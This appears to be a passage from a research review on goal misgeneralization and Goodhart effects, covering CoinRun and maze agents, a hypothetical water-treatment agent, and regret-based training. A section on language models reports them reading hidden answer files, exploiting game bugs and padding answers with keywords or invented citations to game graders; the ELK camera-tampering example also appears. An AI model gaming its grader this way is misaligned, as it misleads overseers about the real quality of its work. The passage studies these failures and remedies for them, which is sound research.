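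Armstrong and colleagues let an agent explore 50 levels with moved coins, without any reward. A proprietary algorithm then produced two reward functions that both fitted the original training, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. After a person picked the second and the agent trained on it, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. The original rewards and some unlabelled images of new levels were therefore enough to work out a goal about the coin. This result does not establish whether the failed agent had formed the coin variable on its own.

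Three tests on the failed agent itself would come close to settling it:

| Test, using levels with moved coins | If the coin's position is missing | If it is unchosen |
|---|---|---|
| Train a probe to read the coin's position from the later layers | No better than on an untrained network | Much better than on an untrained network |
| Retrain only the last layers to get the coin | The agent still misses most coins | The agent soon goes to the coin |
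| Retrain the whole network to get the coin | About as slow as starting afresh on coins | Much faster than starting afresh |

The last comparison needs a control network that has already learned to run and jump but has never seen a coin. Otherwise the failed agent might learn faster just because it can already play the game.

### The cheese was there

The evidence about the maze is better because Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked inside one of the agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. Mini and colleagues tested the agent in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. It reached the cheese in about 71% of them, more often when the cheese was close. Three distances between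 the cheese, the corner and the point where the paths divided predicted its choice with 82% accuracy.

About halfway through the network, they found that 11 of the 128 channels tracked the cheese. Each of these channels is a grid of numbers laid out like the maze, with high values where the cheese is. To check that the agent used them, they replaced their values with those from another maze. The agent's most likely move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. Raising one of the 32,768 numbers in that layer often sent the agent towards the corresponding part of the maze.

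The cheese's position therefore passes the choice test described earlier. When this agent ignored distant cheese and went to the corner, the variable was apparently present but unchosen. The result may not extend to agents whose cheese was always in the same corner during training, because they had no need to look for it. This agent did, since its cheese could be on any of several squares.

### Lines that the agent could not see

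The second maze experiment, with the yellow line, comes closer to a missing variable. The game draws each screen at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks it to 64 by 64 before the agent sees it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that the shrinking made lines invisible about half the time and gems about 20% of the time. When a line vanished, the agent could not have learned to locate it from that image.

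This was only part of the explanation. Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler maze in which both objects were always visible, and trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed. Most still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, which suggests that they did not have a general preference for colour over shape.

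They traced much of this to how computers encode colour. The network receives an image as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using either of those two channels. On a black background, a red line doesn't appear in the green channel. An agent that relies on green therefore detects the yellow gem but not the line, and goes to the gem. If the line is green, the agent can detect both objects and may choose by shape.

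The red line is in such an agent's input, but the part of its network that finds targets apparently does not respond to it. The agent therefore discards information it receives, rather than considering the line as an option and rejecting it. This explanation is incomplete, because an agent's preference between green and red lines accounted for only 56% of the variation in how strongly it preferred the gem to the red line. The researchers also could not explain the behavior of a few agents, including one of 512 trained to find a white line.

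A missing variable does not always lead to a wrong goal. *Understanding RL Vision* describes a CoinRun agent that jumped into a buzzsaw because an enemy briefly hid it from view. The agent had no memory, so it could not distinguish a hidden buzzsaw from no buzzsaw. It was pursuing the same goal as before, but less competently.

Vision-based reward models, which judge an agent's work from images, face the same risks because shrinking an image can make two different outcomes look identical. The maze agents show how this can happen, but they are tiny, so they provide little evidence about how often it happens in large vision models.

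### Language models that exploit their graders

Language models sometimes earn a high score by exploiting a flaw in their grading. This differs from the CoinRun failure, where the reward was correct and the agent scored badly in new levels. But we can still ask whether the model had a variable for what the user wanted.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) planted ways to cheat in 21 text-based games so that researchers could detect cheating automatically. A model could, for example, find a hidden file containing the answer, exploit a bug in the game's code or read its opponent's instructions. Across 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the average rate of cheating was 17.2%, measured over sets of three games. Rates for individual models ranged from 8.5% to 28.5%.

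In a separate experiment, Roth and colleagues gave five models instructions of varying strictness. Some prompts gave only the rules of the game, others told the model to follow the rules, and others forbade hacking and unintended behaviour. All five models cheated less as the instructions became stricter. To do this, a model must be able to tell, at least some of the time, which actions count as cheating. This points to an unchosen variable. The models also cheated more when the games were harder, which suggests that they often play by the rules when they can win that way.

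Some cheating continued even when the instructions forbade it. A model may have known it was cheating, or it may not have counted reading a file as cheating. The rates alone are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

Another approach is to train the model to report on its own behavior. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes training a model to produce a "confession" after its main answer. In it, the model lists the explicit and implicit instructions it had and judges whether it followed them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests confessions to uncover hidden AI misbehavior*. Honestly admitting to hacking a test raises the reward for the confession without lowering the reward for the answer.

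OpenAI argues that honesty should be easier to learn in a confession than in the main answer. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding problem and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so trying to fool the grader earns more reward on average. But the model can usually confess just by showing how it cheated. If the confession grader accepts honest confessions more than half the time and dishonest ones only half the time, honest confessions earn more reward on average.

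A model that accurately reports breaking an implicit instruction must represent what the user wanted well enough to compare it with what happened, so a missing variable cannot explain such a case. However, the training may itself have taught the model to make this comparison, and a model that recognizes a hack when it rereads its answer may not have recognized it while writing.

*U-Space* (2026) avoids the first problem by reading the models' internal states instead of asking them. It uses 100 pairs of responses to the same tasks. One response in each pair does the task, and the other games a stated measure of quality, for instance by stuffing in keywords or inventing citations. In three open models, a readout of the internal states at the end of the response distinguished the two kinds, even for methods of cheating that were not used to build it. This result passes the read-out test, but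 it does not show that the models use the information when they decide how to answer.

Together, these results make an unchosen variable the better explanation for much of this cheating. But they concern an unusually favourable case, because the model can see its instructions and its own actions. A language model that runs a waterworks from cloudiness readings could honestly confess to every instruction it broke and still not mention a contaminant that doesn't make the water cloudy.

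### Have these agents learned a goal?

Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, called the evidence for goal misgeneralization speculative. All the examples she found were demonstrations, some with crude differences between training and test, and none had caused real-world harm. More fundamentally, researchers had observed only behaviour, so they could not know what goal, if any, a system had learned. It might just be following a bad rule of thumb. It can also be hard to tell a wrong goal from a loss of competence. A classifier that treats a ruler in the photograph as a sign that a tumour is malignant could be described as good at detecting rulers or bad at detecting malignancy.

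One reply is that the definitions concern behaviour. Shah and colleagues say that a model need not represent a goal or have any "desire" to pursue it. Hadshar acknowledges that a capable system that behaves as if it had the wrong goal is misaligned in practice, whatever is happening inside it.

Researchers can also use behavioural tests to distinguish between explanations. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes that an agent intended an outcome only if it would have acted differently had the outcome been guaranteed anyway. The paper applies this test to CoinRun. The agent with standard training behaves the same way when the coin is guaranteed, so it did not intend to get the coin, while the agent trained on varied coin positions changes its behaviour, so it did intend to get it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) separates a wrong goal from incompetence by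 checking that agents which do badly on the true goal still do well on the proxy.

Mini and colleagues answer part of the objection, since they examined the agent's inner workings as well as its behaviour. But the goal they located was the intended one, the cheese. They did not find a corresponding representation of the corner, so the agent may still go there out of a habit of moving up and right. The CoinRun agent that ran through the end wall seems even more likely to have acted out of habit.

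The objection therefore gives some reason not to describe these agents as planners that score outcomes. It is weaker against the distinction between missing and unchosen variables, which can also apply to habits. Researchers can ask whether a network represents the coin's position without first deciding whether its tendency to move right counts as a goal.

### More varied training or a new variable

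More varied training can correct an unchosen variable, provided the variation separates the proxy from the intended goal. The CoinRun agent trained on 100,000 different levels, but the coin was at the end of every one, so the variety did not help. In the experiment with apples and shields, agents trained for 100 steps instead of 25 met situations without monsters, and then behaved almost exactly like agents trained for 200. The amount of variation needed differs by case. In the maze, the agent kept relying on the cheese's usual location until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the order of training can also matter.

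If the variable is missing, the same remedy has a different effect. In the earlier example, an agent that could observe only cloudiness gave it a weight of 2.8 instead of 1 because cloudiness had a correlation of 0.9 with the contaminant. If more varied water reduced the correlation to 0.3, the agent would learn a weight of 1.6, but it would be no better at detecting the contaminant.

Varied training could still make the agent safer by making it more cautious. In the earlier example, clean water was worth 1 and the slower treatment 0.9. If half of the clear samples in training were contaminated, accepting clear water would be worth 0.5 on average, so the agent would learn to use the slower treatment every time. An agent that could detect the contaminant would treat only the contaminated half and average 0.95.

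To get that better result, the designers must first add a sensor or another source of information about the contaminant, then train the agent on water where cloudiness and the contaminant do not go together. Without that training, the agent might still optimize for low cloudiness, leaving the contaminant variable available but unchosen.

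## What optimization does to the proxy: Goodhart effects

A proxy can fail because the world changes, for example when the plant starts drawing water from a different river. An agent can also make a proxy fail by optimizing it, because the easiest way to lower cloudiness may not affect the contaminant. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimizing a proxy weakens or reverses its link to the target. *Embedded Agency* traces the name to Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control.

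### A cheaper way to clear the water

Suppose the water agent learned the earlier proxy, 0.9X, from untreated water. It counts a fall of 1 standard deviation in cloudiness X as a fall of 0.9 standard deviations in the contaminant level V. After training, the town gives the agent two treatments and a budget of 6. Filtering costs 3 and lowers both X and V by 1 standard deviation. A clarifier, a chemical that makes particles sink, costs 1 and lowers X by 1 standard deviation without changing V.

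| Plan | Fall in cloudiness | Fall in contaminant according to the proxy | Actual fall in contaminant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter twice | 2 | 1.8 | 2 |
| Add six doses of clarifier | 6 | 5.4 | 0 |

The agent buys clarifier, which makes the water very clear but removes no contaminant. If the plant had previously spent the 6 on filtering, the contaminant level is now 2 higher than it was. The agent planned well and predicted the cloudiness correctly. A less capable agent that had not worked out what the clarifier does would have filtered the water.

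This failure requires both a missing variable and an action that separates X from V in a way the training data did not show. The agent represents its own actions, so the proxy could have included C, the dose of clarifier. If the graded training samples had included clarified water, the best predictor of V would have been 0.9(X + C), because X + C is how cloudy the water was before treatment. A dose of clarifier lowers X by 1 and raises C by 1, so it would not have improved the agent's score, and the agent would have filtered instead.

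### Four forms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four forms of Goodhart effect: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The clarifier is an example of the causal form, but the water agent could encounter any of the four.

The regressional form arises because anyone who selects for an imperfect proxy also selects for its errors. Suppose the agent cannot treat water and only chooses the clearest of 100 sources. On average, the chosen source will be about 2.5 standard deviations clearer than the mean, but its contaminant level will be only about 2.3 standard deviations below the mean. An agent that assumed the two matched would slightly overestimate how clean the water is, though the clearest source would still be its best choice. The proxy 0.9X already corrects for this overestimate. Because such a correction is possible, *Embedded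 Agency* calls the regressional form the easiest to beat.

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) proved that as this kind of selection becomes stricter, the average value of the goal keeps rising with the proxy if the goal and the proxy's error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error. But the correlation between goal and proxy among the selected cases falls towards zero. For the water agent, the correlation drops from 0.9 to about 0.57 among sources at least two standard deviations clearer than average, although these sources are much cleaner than most. They call this the benign Goodhart's law. A falling correlation is therefore not in itself a sign of harm.

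In the extremal form, selection leads to cases where the usual relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that underestimates wind speeds above its design limit. At the waterworks, acid might occasionally leak into a reservoir, making the water exceptionally clear while dissolving the contaminant out of the rock. Such leaks could be too rare to affect the training correlation, but an agent searching for the clearest water would find them.

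Whether extreme selection helps or harms depends on how often extreme errors occur. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguished a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They proved that which form occurs depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of the strong form, very large errors are fairly common and tend to occur when the goal's value is low. In one version, the goal averages 1 across all cases but only about 0.001 among cases where the proxy exceeds 30.

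The causal form occurs when someone changes the proxy, or something connected with it, instead of choosing among cases as they are. Manheim and Garrabrant call cases like the clarifier "metric manipulation", and compare them to a teacher raising students' grades without teaching them anything. The causal form does not require extreme values, since even the first dose of clarifier removes no contaminant. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how this could happen with language models. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to favour length, and a model optimized against it will write longer answers that are no better.

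The adversarial form involves another agent with different goals. If the operators of an upstream factory knew that the plant checks only cloudiness, they could add clarifier to their waste and discharge the contaminant unnoticed. Manheim and Garrabrant also include the "cobra effect", named after a story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. The agent's use of clarifier could also count as a cobra effect, depending on which of the two earlier descriptions of the agent is right. If the agent has its own goal about cloudiness, the designers have in effect rewarded it for a metric, and it has found an easy way to improve that metric. If its goal is about the contaminant, it has made a causal mistake.

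### Which forms does a missing variable make likely?

If the variables an agent can represent do not fully determine the intended one, regressional Goodhart is certain to occur, but it usually does little harm.

The causal form is a greater risk. An agent that represented the contaminant could discover that the clarifier does not remove it, and an agent with the right goal would then stop using the clarifier. The water agent cannot discover this from its instruments. After each dose, the water becomes as clear as the agent predicted, so its experience only confirms its plan.

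A missing variable also makes the extremal form harder to avoid. The agent can notice that the water is unusually clear, but not that clear water is no longer clean, which also makes it vulnerable to the factory. But the agent cannot deliberately hide a contaminant it does not represent.

None of these effects requires a missing variable. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that causal effects can occur even when the person intervening understands the relationships perfectly. An agent that could detect the contaminant but whose goal was clear water would also buy the clarifier, knowing that it left the contaminant in the water.

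### Leaving things out of the objective

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked when optimizing an incomplete objective must eventually do harm. In their model, the world has L attributes, and people's utility U rises with each one. A constraint C(s) ≤ 0 limits which states s are possible. C also rises with every attribute, so once the constraint binds, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a lowest possible value, its floor. People give a robot a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and ignores the others, and the robot increases the proxy until it approaches its highest possible value.

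Theorem 1 shows that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. The lowest value may be tolerable, so this is not necessarily a disaster.

Theorem 2 gives a condition under which optimizing an incomplete proxy can make utility arbitrarily low. Suppose that, for every utility level u, the possible states with utility of at least u form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, this means that changing the world too far in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. Under this condition, for any u, any incomplete proxy and any omitted attribute, fully optimizing the proxy brings utility down to u or below if the attribute's lower bound is low enough. If any of these sets is not compact,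 there is no such guarantee.

The floor limits how much utility can be lost. Suppose utility is a + b, the constraint is e^a + e^b ≤ 2, and both attributes start at 0. A robot that optimizes only a can raise it to at most about 0.69, however far it lowers b. If the floor of b is −10, utility falls from 0 to about −9.3, and if the floor is −100, it falls to about −99.3.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. In a simplified version, no attribute can fall below zero and the proxy is the sum of the first two:

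| State | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The optimizer raises utility at first and passes through the best possible state, but it continues because the proxy can still rise. Utility falls below its starting level only after the proxy passes 14, which is within about 1% of the proxy's maximum. The remaining small increase in the proxy lowers utility by nearly 2 units. The floor of zero limits the loss, so this version does not show the unlimited losses of Theorem 2.

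In this model, designers omit attributes from the robot's objective but not from its world model, so the robot might accurately predict its effects on the community and still have no reason to change what it does. The argument for Theorem 1 also applies to an agent whose world model lacks the omitted variable, provided that the agent reaches the proxy's maximum. Such an agent can divert money from filtering to clarifier without representing what filtering was for, because it only needs to predict that the switch makes the water clearer. But a missing variable may also make an agent a worse optimizer. If the contaminant slowly corroded the pumps, the agent could not predict the breakdowns and might never reach the clearest possible water.

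The early gains in the recommendation example may not carry over to the clarifier. People value the recommendation proxy's attributes for their own sake, so raising them helps at first. But cloudiness may matter only as a sign of contamination, in which case even the first dose of clarifier is useless.

The remedies apply even less well here. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse one in which the robot holds every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. But the water agent cannot deliberately hold constant a variable it does not represent. Another remedy is for people to update the proxy regularly to cover the attributes that matter most at the time. The water agent's designers could notice the contamination in laboratory results and switch the agent off, but they could not give it a new objective about the contaminant.

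### Treating a step as the goal

An objective can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) models an agent that values a step towards a goal as though it were worth something in itself.

The model has three states. The agent begins in a common state with a reward of 0. Each time it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε and reaches an intermediate state, where the reward is −1. From there it can go on to the goal, which gives a large reward M, and then return to the common state. It can also stay in the intermediate state indefinitely.

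If M is 20 and ε is 0.01, a full cycle takes 102 time steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 per time step. If the proxy gives the intermediate step a reward of 1 instead of −1, a full cycle earns about 0.21 per time step under the proxy, but staying at the intermediate step earns 1. An agent that maximizes the proxy will stay there and receive a true reward of −1 at every time step, the worst possible result. A proxy reward of 0.2 for the intermediate step, a hundredth of the reward for the goal, would have the same effect.

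Marklund and colleagues proved this for any proxy that mixes the true reward with each state's value, meaning the reward a person expects to follow from it. However small the share of value in the mixture, the agent ends up with the worst policy if M is large enough and ε small enough. They also showed how such a proxy could arise. People comparing two short clips of behaviour often prefer the one that seems more likely to lead to a good outcome. A learner that assumes they judge only what happens in the clip will treat promising states as rewarding in themselves. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there.

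The agent in this model fails even though it represents all three states, but a missing variable can cause the same failure. Suppose the agent cannot distinguish the intermediate step from the goal. If its training data came from full cycles, the data contained both equally often, so the nearest proxy it can represent gives each the average reward of 9.5, and the agent will value staying at the intermediate step at 9.5 per time step. A water agent that could not tell a filter being cleaned from a clean filter might keep cleaning it indefinitely.

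The result depends on the environment. According to Marklund and colleagues, the danger arises when the agent cannot often return to states with high rewards but can easily stay in promising states with low rewards. They proved the theorem only for their three-state example, and they expect real learned rewards to mix means and ends less neatly than their definition requires.

### When a proxy is harmless

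Many proxies cause no trouble because the agent's best way of improving the proxy also improves the target. If the agent had no clarifier, it could clear the water only by filtering it, so pursuing its goal about cloudiness would lower the contaminant by 2. The same would happen if the clarifier cost more than 3 a dose, since filtering would then be cheaper.

A proxy may also be harmless if pursuing it takes nothing away from the target. If the filters ran on a separate budget that the agent could not draw on, the clarifier would do no good, but it would not leave more contaminant in the water either.

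The harm from optimizing a proxy also depends on how much people value the proxy for its own sake. In an earlier example, the designers disliked cloudiness with weight 1 and the contaminant with weight 2, and the agent learned a penalty of 2.8 for cloudiness alone. Six doses of clarifier and filtering twice are each worth 6 to the designers. The agent chooses the clarifier and overestimates its value at 16.8, but the designers lose nothing by getting clarifier instead of filtering. If they disliked the contaminant any more, filtering would be better.

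Weak optimization can also keep a proxy safe. In the recommendation example, stopping at any point before the last 1% would have left people no worse off than at the start. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested how often strong optimization does harm in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They generated small artificial environments with random pairs of true and proxy rewards, and gradually increased the optimization pressure. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward first rose and then fell.

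Their explanation is geometric. If each policy is described by how often it takes each action in each state, the possible policies form a solid with flat faces. The proxy is a direction, and the agent tries to move as far as it can in that direction. When the angle between the proxy and the true reward is small, both lead to the same corner. Past a critical angle, the proxy leads to a different corner, and the agent may pass better policies on the way. The 19.3% figure depends on how the researchers sampled the environments and rewards, so it is little guide to realistic tasks. Even a proxy that causes no fall in true reward may lead to a poor result.

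### Staying close to familiar behaviour

A high correlation between the proxy and the goal is reassuring only if it holds across the agent's options. In untreated water, the correlation between clarity and cleanliness is 0.9. Among the ways of spending a budget of 6 on the two treatments, it is −1, because each unit of money moved from filtering to clarifier makes the water clearer but dirtier.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore measure the correlation under a particular base policy, such as typical human driving. They say that reward hacking occurs when optimizing a correlated proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy does. For example, a high average speed usually means traffic is flowing well. But simulated self-driving cars trained to maximize it learned to block the on-ramps, which kept the motorway fast and left other drivers waiting indefinitely.

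Their remedy is to penalize behaviour that is rare under the base policy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derived a guarantee for a similar method by considering the worst true reward that has the stated correlation with the proxy. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. If r is their correlation and g is the new policy's average proxy reward, then

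gain in true reward ≥ r·g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²).

Here χ² measures how much the new policy's states and actions differ from the base policy's, and it grows quickly when the new policy favours states and actions that were rare under the base policy. Suppose r = 0.9 and the new policy shifts a normally distributed proxy reward upwards. For a shift of one standard deviation, the bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.53. For a shift of two, the bound is −1.27, so it no longer rules out a loss. A correlation of 0.9 therefore justifies only modest optimization, unless the designers know more about how the two rewards are related.

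The bound does not apply if the agent does something that the base policy never does. At the waterworks, adding the clarifier is such an action if the clarifier is new, so a penalty on unfamiliar actions would discourage it even though the agent knows nothing about the contaminant.

The method is less reliable when the agent uses familiar actions in new circumstances. The guarantee requires χ² to cover everything the true reward depends on, including the contaminant. Both groups estimate χ² with a network trained to tell the new behaviour from the old. If this network receives only the agent's inputs, it cannot detect that clear water is now more often contaminated, so it will underestimate the change. Even with suitable inputs, the network needs thorough training. Liu and colleagues found that policies trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' original method still reached situations the base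 policy had not covered, and that training the network for longer reduced this.

Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments suggest that the method prevents disasters more reliably than it recovers what the proxy leaves out:

| Simulated task (higher is better) | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, best penalty | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
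| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |

In the pandemic task, the proxy ignored the political damage caused by restrictions. The best penalty turned a large loss into a small gain, but achieved only about 20% of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. In the glucose task, the best penalty achieved about 86%. The researchers also used the true reward to identify the best penalty, which is impossible for designers who cannot measure that reward.

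Liu and colleagues tested the effect of omitted features more directly. One version of their method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and protects against the worst-case weights. It did best when that assumption was right, but its performance fell when the true reward included features missing from its list. The performance of the version without a list barely fell. Designers who suspect that a variable is missing should therefore prefer the version without a list, even though it is more cautious.

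### How much optimization is safe?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe when given almost any fixed objective about outcomes. In their model, avoiding catastrophe requires the proxy to carry a minimum amount of information about what people want. That minimum is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of alternatives needed because any particular outcome may be unattainable. They suggest that it could reach millions or billions of terabytes for an agent that manages software.

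That conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. Suppose performance ranges up to 1, the safety threshold is 0.5, and optimizing an arbitrary objective achieves about 0.01. If no outcome is attainable more than one time in a million on average, the formula requires only about 2.3 million bits, less than a third of a megabyte. The larger figures arise only if safe outcomes are astronomically rare. The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome, or of one group of similar outcomes, gives no information about the values of the rest. People's values are more regular than that, although the researchers doubt that this regularity would solve the problem.

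They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under mild conditions, however little information the designers can convey, there is some proxy that, with a limited amount of optimization, does better than an agent with no information. The theorem guarantees only that one such proxy exists, and others may have no safe level of optimization. Suppose the water agent starts by splitting its budget equally between the two treatments, which lowers the contaminant by 1. Even slight optimization of cloudiness then moves money from filtering to clarifier and makes the result worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) makes the general point that reducing optimization pressure does not repair an unreliable reward signal.

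Where a safe level does exist, designers still have to find it. Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule for stopping training that provably avoids the fall in true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that the true reward may start to fall while the proxy is still improving, so it recommends deciding when to stop using separate evidence about quality that the optimizer cannot influence. At the waterworks, this would mean continuing to send samples to the laboratory. *MONA* (2025) adds that the strength of a penalty is especially hard to choose when the overseer cannot detect the failure.

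Limiting optimization can also reduce performance. Under one proposal, quantilization, an agent aims to do fairly well relative to a reference distribution of results rather than as well as possible. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that making agents optimize less strongly in every situation would reduce performance too much to be a worthwhile safeguard. That objection is weaker against penalties on unfamiliar actions, which need not make an agent worse at planning with treatments whose effects the designers have already measured.

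## Finding the substitution by testing behaviour before deployment

An agent that aims at clear water runs the plant the same way as one that aims at clean water, as long as clear water is clean. To find out which one they have, the designers can test it in a situation where the two would act differently, such as a trial run with filters and clarifier both available. If it spends the whole budget on clarifier, they learn about the substitution before anyone drinks the water.

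### What a test needs

Testing before deployment can reveal the substitution only if the designers can produce a situation that distinguishes the proxy from the intended goal and can score the intended variable in it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, which studies a way to find such situations automatically, states both conditions as assumptions.

Suppose the trial plant has no clarifier. The agent filters the water, because nothing else makes it clearer, and the laboratory correctly finds that the contaminant has fallen. This result is no evidence of what the agent will do once it can buy clarifier. Random trials are not much better if distinguishing situations are rare. If one trial in 1,000 is distinguishing, 1,000 trials have a 37% chance of missing all such situations, and it takes about 3,000 trials to reduce that chance to 5%.

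Now suppose the trial plant has clarifier but the laboratory is closed, so the designers can check only the cloudiness meter. The agent adds six doses and gets a better score than filtering would have earned. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a similar case in which people judge possible futures by what a camera would show. Some sequences of actions tamper with the camera so that it shows happy people whatever is really happening.

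Designers who know that clarifier removes no contaminant could detect the substitution without the laboratory by looking at what the agent buys, but this catches only the failures they already understand.

A low score does not prove that the agent has the wrong goal either. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that robot models' success rates fell from above 90% on a standard set of tasks to 0.0% when testers varied the objects, starting positions, instructions and surroundings. Those robots may have lost the ability to do the tasks, so testers also need to check how well an agent scores on the proxy.

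### Levels that separate two goals

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* gives these ideas an exact form. A level θ is one possible situation, such as a particular maze. V^R(π; θ) is the total discounted reward that policy π can expect in that level under goal R. The true goal is R, the proxy is R̃, and both are scaled so that total reward lies between 0 and 1. The researchers then define two kinds of level:

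- A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for R̃ is also optimal for R.
- A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for R̃ falls more than C short of the best possible reward under R.

A plant with only filters is a non-distinguishing level. If the plant also has clarifier, the best plan for clarity removes no contaminant, although another plan could remove 2 units. If removing 2 units counts as a reward of 1, this level is C-distinguishing for any C below 1.

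The definition requires only that some optimal policy for the proxy does badly. If two plans make the water equally clear but only one removes the contaminant, an agent that optimizes for clarity might choose that one by chance. So an agent can pass a test in a distinguishing level and still have the wrong goal.

Let distinguishing levels make up a proportion α of training and a larger proportion β of deployment. All other levels are non-distinguishing. Ordinary training looks for the policy with the highest average reward, but in practice it stops at one that is merely close, say within ε of the best. Theorem 1 concerns what can happen when α ≤ ε. There is then a policy π that is optimal for the proxy in deployment and satisfies both

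max V^R(·; training) − V^R(π; training) ≤ ε

max V^R(·; deployment) − V^R(π; deployment) > βC.

The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. It loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α. Suppose that 1% of training levels and 90% of deployment levels are distinguishing, C is 0.5, and training stops within 0.02 of the best. The policy then loses at most 0.01 in training, so training could still produce it, but it loses more than 0.45 in deployment.

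The proposed remedy is to train against the worst case. A policy's regret in a level is how far it falls short of the best possible reward there:

G^R(π; θ) = max V^R(·; θ) − V^R(π; θ).

An adversary, which is a program that chooses the training levels, looks for levels where the current policy has high regret, and the policy learns to reduce it. If the policy ignores the cheese in a maze, for example, the adversary can keep moving the cheese away from the usual place. Theorem 2 says that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, then for every distribution Λ over the levels,

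max V^R(·; Λ) − V^R(π; Λ) ≤ ε.

The proportion α no longer matters. In this setting the policy observes which level it is in, so some policy acts optimally in every level, and the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in each level, and therefore in any mixture of levels. Conversely, a policy that stays within ε of the best under every mixture has a regret of at most ε in each level.

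The adversary looks for high regret, not just low reward, because low reward can also mean that a level is impossible. Regret in an impossible level is zero, since no policy could have done better. When the researchers tried an adversary that minimized reward, typically about 80% of the levels it collected were impossible, with the cheese walled off, and the agents did badly even in ordinary levels.

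### Three grid worlds

The researchers tested both kinds of training in three simulated worlds where a mouse moves through a 13-by-13-square maze. They varied the proportion of distinguishing levels in the training set from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tried training without any. Ordinary training drew levels from this mixture at random.

| World | True goal | Proxy | Distinguishing levels ordinary training needed |
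|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |

With fewer distinguishing levels than this, the agents did poorly on the true goal in new distinguishing levels. They were still competent, since they did well in ordinary levels and scored highly on the proxy in the distinguishing ones. In CoinRun, randomizing the coin's position in 2% of levels was enough to make a large difference, so the proportion needed depends on the task.

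Regret-based training needed fewer distinguishing levels. Its adversary stored 4,096 levels where it estimated that the agent's regret was high. One version could only reuse levels drawn from the mixture, while a more flexible version also created similar levels by editing stored ones, for instance by moving a wall. In Cheese in the Corner, every version succeeded when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The strongest version, which edited levels and used the exact value of the best possible reward, was highly robust in all three worlds even when only 1 level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

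When the mixture contained no distinguishing levels, regret-based training also failed unless the edits could create some. In the main experiments, edits could move walls or the mouse's starting point but not the cheese. When the researchers allowed edits that moved the cheese or changed the numbers of keys and chests, the adversary filled its store with distinguishing levels absent from the mixture.

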